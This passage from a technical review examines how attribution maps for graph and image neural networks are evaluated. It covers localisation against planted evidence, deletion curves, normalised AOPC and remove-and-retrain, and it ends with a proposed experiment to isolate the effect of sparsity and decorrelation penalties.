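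| BA2grid | 0.806 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 0.731 |
| BA2Motif | 0.769 → 1.000 | 0.843 → 0.965 |
| GridHouse | 0.696 → 1.000 | 0.953 → 0.900 |

The recursive network's maps are mediocre when judged by the planted shape alone but perfect when judged by the counting rule. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that the convolutional networks tended to use the planted rule, but on BA2Motif the convolutional network in the table fits the counting rule better.

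They infer what the network does from the maps, which assumes that CAM is faithful. Adding one link to the random part of a ring graph would test directly whether the network counts links, because a network that does should then predict a house. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) reports a similarly direct test of a network with 99.64% accuracy. The network was supposed to detect four nodes that are all linked to one another, but it also accepted six other shapes, so its high accuracy on the benchmark had not shown that it learned the intended rule.

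A well-placed map can still be unfaithful. Zhao et al. (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, trained a network on graphs in which both a planted shape and the rest of the graph predicted the label. A faithful explanation should have exposed this bias, but the maps from the explanation method PGExplainer closely matched the planted shape, much as they did for an unbiased network.

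### Benchmarks that leave no other way

Known evidence is still useful despite Faber and colleagues' objection, and they recommended building better benchmarks with it. Localisation does bear on faithfulness when only the planted evidence can predict the label. An accurate network then has to use that evidence, so a map that misses it must be unfaithful.

In HouseColors, the fourth dataset that Fontanesi and colleagues used, the label depends on whether a house is green or blue. The average number of links covers the same range in both classes, so counting links doesn't help tell them apart. CAM scored between 0.990 and 0.996 against the planted house for all three architectures.

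*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) also supports the reply. On three datasets with known evidence, scores based on that evidence correlated strongly with scores based on changing the graph and observing how the prediction changes. But this compared explanation methods on the same task, so it doesn't show that the two kinds of score would agree about networks trained with different penalties.

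Even a well-built benchmark leaves some room for error. A network may use suppressor variables as well as the planted evidence, and an attribution method may mark a conspicuous shape whether or not the network uses it. Researchers can check for the second problem by testing the method on a network trained to use a shortcut.

The Benzene task is probably close to the ideal case for judging faithfulness by placement. CAM placed the unpenalised network's contributions almost entirely on the ring, so the small Gini gain for Grad-CAM there may well be a gain in faithfulness. In brain scans and ordinary photographs, the surroundings are often enough to predict the label, so better placement is much weaker evidence of faithfulness.

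### Deletion curves from different networks

Deletion curves need no known evidence, but a penalty that makes a network more fragile steepens its curve even for a random ranking. Suppose two networks give these probabilities for the correct class:

| Pixels masked | Ordinary, random order | Ordinary, map order | Penalised, random order | Penalised, map order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
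| 50% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A standard comparison uses only the two map-order columns, where the penalised network does better, with 0.20 against 0.40. But masking random pixels already brings the penalised network down to 0.40. Subtracting each network's map curve from its random curve shows how much of the fall its map accounts for. This is 0.30 for the ordinary network and 0.20 for the penalised one, which reverses the result. SaliencyDecor's smaller deletion area on handwritten digits could partly reflect the same fragility to random masking.

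Instead of subtracting, *EvalAttAI* (2023) rescales the results so that every network's random curve equals one. With the averages above, this gives 0.57 for the ordinary network and 0.50 for the penalised one, so the penalised network again does better. Neither correction is obviously better, so a claimed gain is more convincing if it holds under both. Publishing the random curves would let readers check whether it does.

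Confidence causes a similar problem. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary and adversarially trained image networks using nine attribution methods. The adversarially trained networks consistently scored better on deletion, and the ordinary ones on insertion. Average confidence was 0.89 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the adversarially trained version. If both deletion curves fell in a straight line to zero, the areas under them would be about 0.45 and 0.28, so the less confident network would get the better score even if its map were no better.

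Sparsity penalties have an advantage on these tests that subtracting a random curve doesn't remove. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two linear models, one with weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and the other with weights (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2). For an input of four ones, both models output 1, and each model's weights are a perfectly faithful map. Removing inputs from the largest weight to the smallest lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The average for the second model is 0.90, which is better only because that model relies on fewer inputs.

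A random order gives an average of 0.625 for both models, so subtracting it leaves 0.125 and 0.275. Edin and colleagues instead rescale each score between the worst and best possible orders for that model and input. The worst order gives 0.50 in the first model and 0.35 in the second, and the best gives 0.75 and 0.90, so both faithful maps now get a perfect score of 1. (Their printed formula subtracts the best score where it should subtract the worst, but their algorithm has it right.)

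Finding the best and worst orders takes a lot of computation. Twelve words have 479 million possible orders, so for longer inputs Edin and colleagues use an approximate search that keeps only the most promising ones. With 70 image patches and the five best orders kept at each step, this search would take about 25,000 evaluations per image. That is feasible for a sample of images, but not if the search orders individual pixels instead of patches.

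They also found eleven studies at leading machine learning venues that compared such scores between models without this correction.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Deletion curves also depend on how a network reacts to masked images, which are unlike those it was trained on. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods on one ResNet-50 and found that the ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels.

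Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the map is good, accuracy should fall sharply.

When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels from ImageNet images at random, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. So most of the original drop occurred because the images were unfamiliar to the network, not because they lacked information.

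But the retrained network differs from the one that produced the map. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and their demonstration shows why it matters. They generated data with 16 inputs that share a strong noise term, only four of which carry a signal. They then removed inputs following the worst possible ranking, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Performance fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held up until they began removing the informative inputs, which they count in favour of ROAR.

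The demonstration looks different when judged by faithfulness, because the original linear model does depend on the 12 inputs. They are suppressor variables, which the model uses to cancel the shared noise. The curve without retraining shows what the model relies on, while ROAR shows which inputs carry information about the label. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features of a dataset.

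This is a particular problem for sparsity penalties. Suppose a seabird classifier trained with such a penalty uses only the water, and its map faithfully marks the water. If we remove the water from every photograph and retrain the network, it can learn to use the bird and stay accurate, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues warn that when a model explicitly selects features, for example through L1 regularisation, one should first mask the inputs it is known to ignore. But nobody knows which inputs a deep network ignores when it uses different pixels in every photograph.

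The retrained network may also learn from the gaps. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels are an extra cue. For example, if a map marks a bird precisely, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole.

More recent criticism concerns the shape of the map. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. ROAD is the test used for many of the results on pruning and adversarial training.

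This is probably because connected holes remove more information than scattered ones. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs without using a map. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. A sparsity penalty that produces isolated peaks would therefore tend to score worse on ROAR than a penalty that produces smooth patches. Random pixels are too weak a control for a smooth map, and the same map shifted to a random position would be a fairer one.

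*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) proposes a different score, designed to avoid unfamiliar images and allow comparisons between models. It reports a trade-off between this score and accuracy across design choices for ImageNet networks, which is another reason to compare penalties at equal accuracy.

### An experiment that would isolate a penalty's effect

A decisive experiment would train five groups of networks: one with a sparsity penalty, one with a decorrelation penalty, one with both, one with neither, and one with an unrelated regulariser such as dropout. Comparing the first four groups would separate the effects of the two penalties and show whether they interact. The fifth would show whether any regulariser would have had the same effect.

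The comparison should be between networks of equal accuracy. The simplest way to do this is to train networks at several penalty strengths, save each one at many points during training, and plot map quality against accuracy.

Several random seeds are essential. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) notes that models with the same architecture and similar performance can get very different masking scores when only their initial weights differ. If a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.04, detecting a true difference of 0.04 four times out of five takes about 16 runs per group, and detecting a difference of 0.02 at the same rate takes about 63.

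The data should come in two versions. In one, only the planted evidence predicts the label. In the other, a second fragment appears alongside it in a known share of the training examples, as in Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues' test with fragments P and Q. With five groups, two versions and 16 runs, the experiment needs 160 networks at each setting of the penalties, which is manageable for small molecules.

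The attribution methods should include CAM and standard Grad-CAM at the same layer, integrated gradients, and a map of a single channel. Comparing CAM with integrated gradients would help show whether a penalty has changed which inputs the network uses or only rearranged its internal features.

Every map needs a localisation score and a faithfulness score. To measure faithfulness, the researchers could run deletion curves with several replacement values, alongside random curves and the best and worst orders. *GInX-Eval* (2023) adds two controls, the correct ranking of the evidence and its reverse. Neither score should appear in the training objective. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) builds penalties from insertion and deletion scores, so a network trained with them needs an independent test.

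The most direct check is to edit the input realistically and see whether the prediction changes. In a molecule, one can replace the benzene ring with a different ring of the same size, or remove the accompanying fragment and keep the ring. If removing the fragment changes the penalised network's prediction but its map marks only the ring, the penalty has made the map better placed but less faithful.
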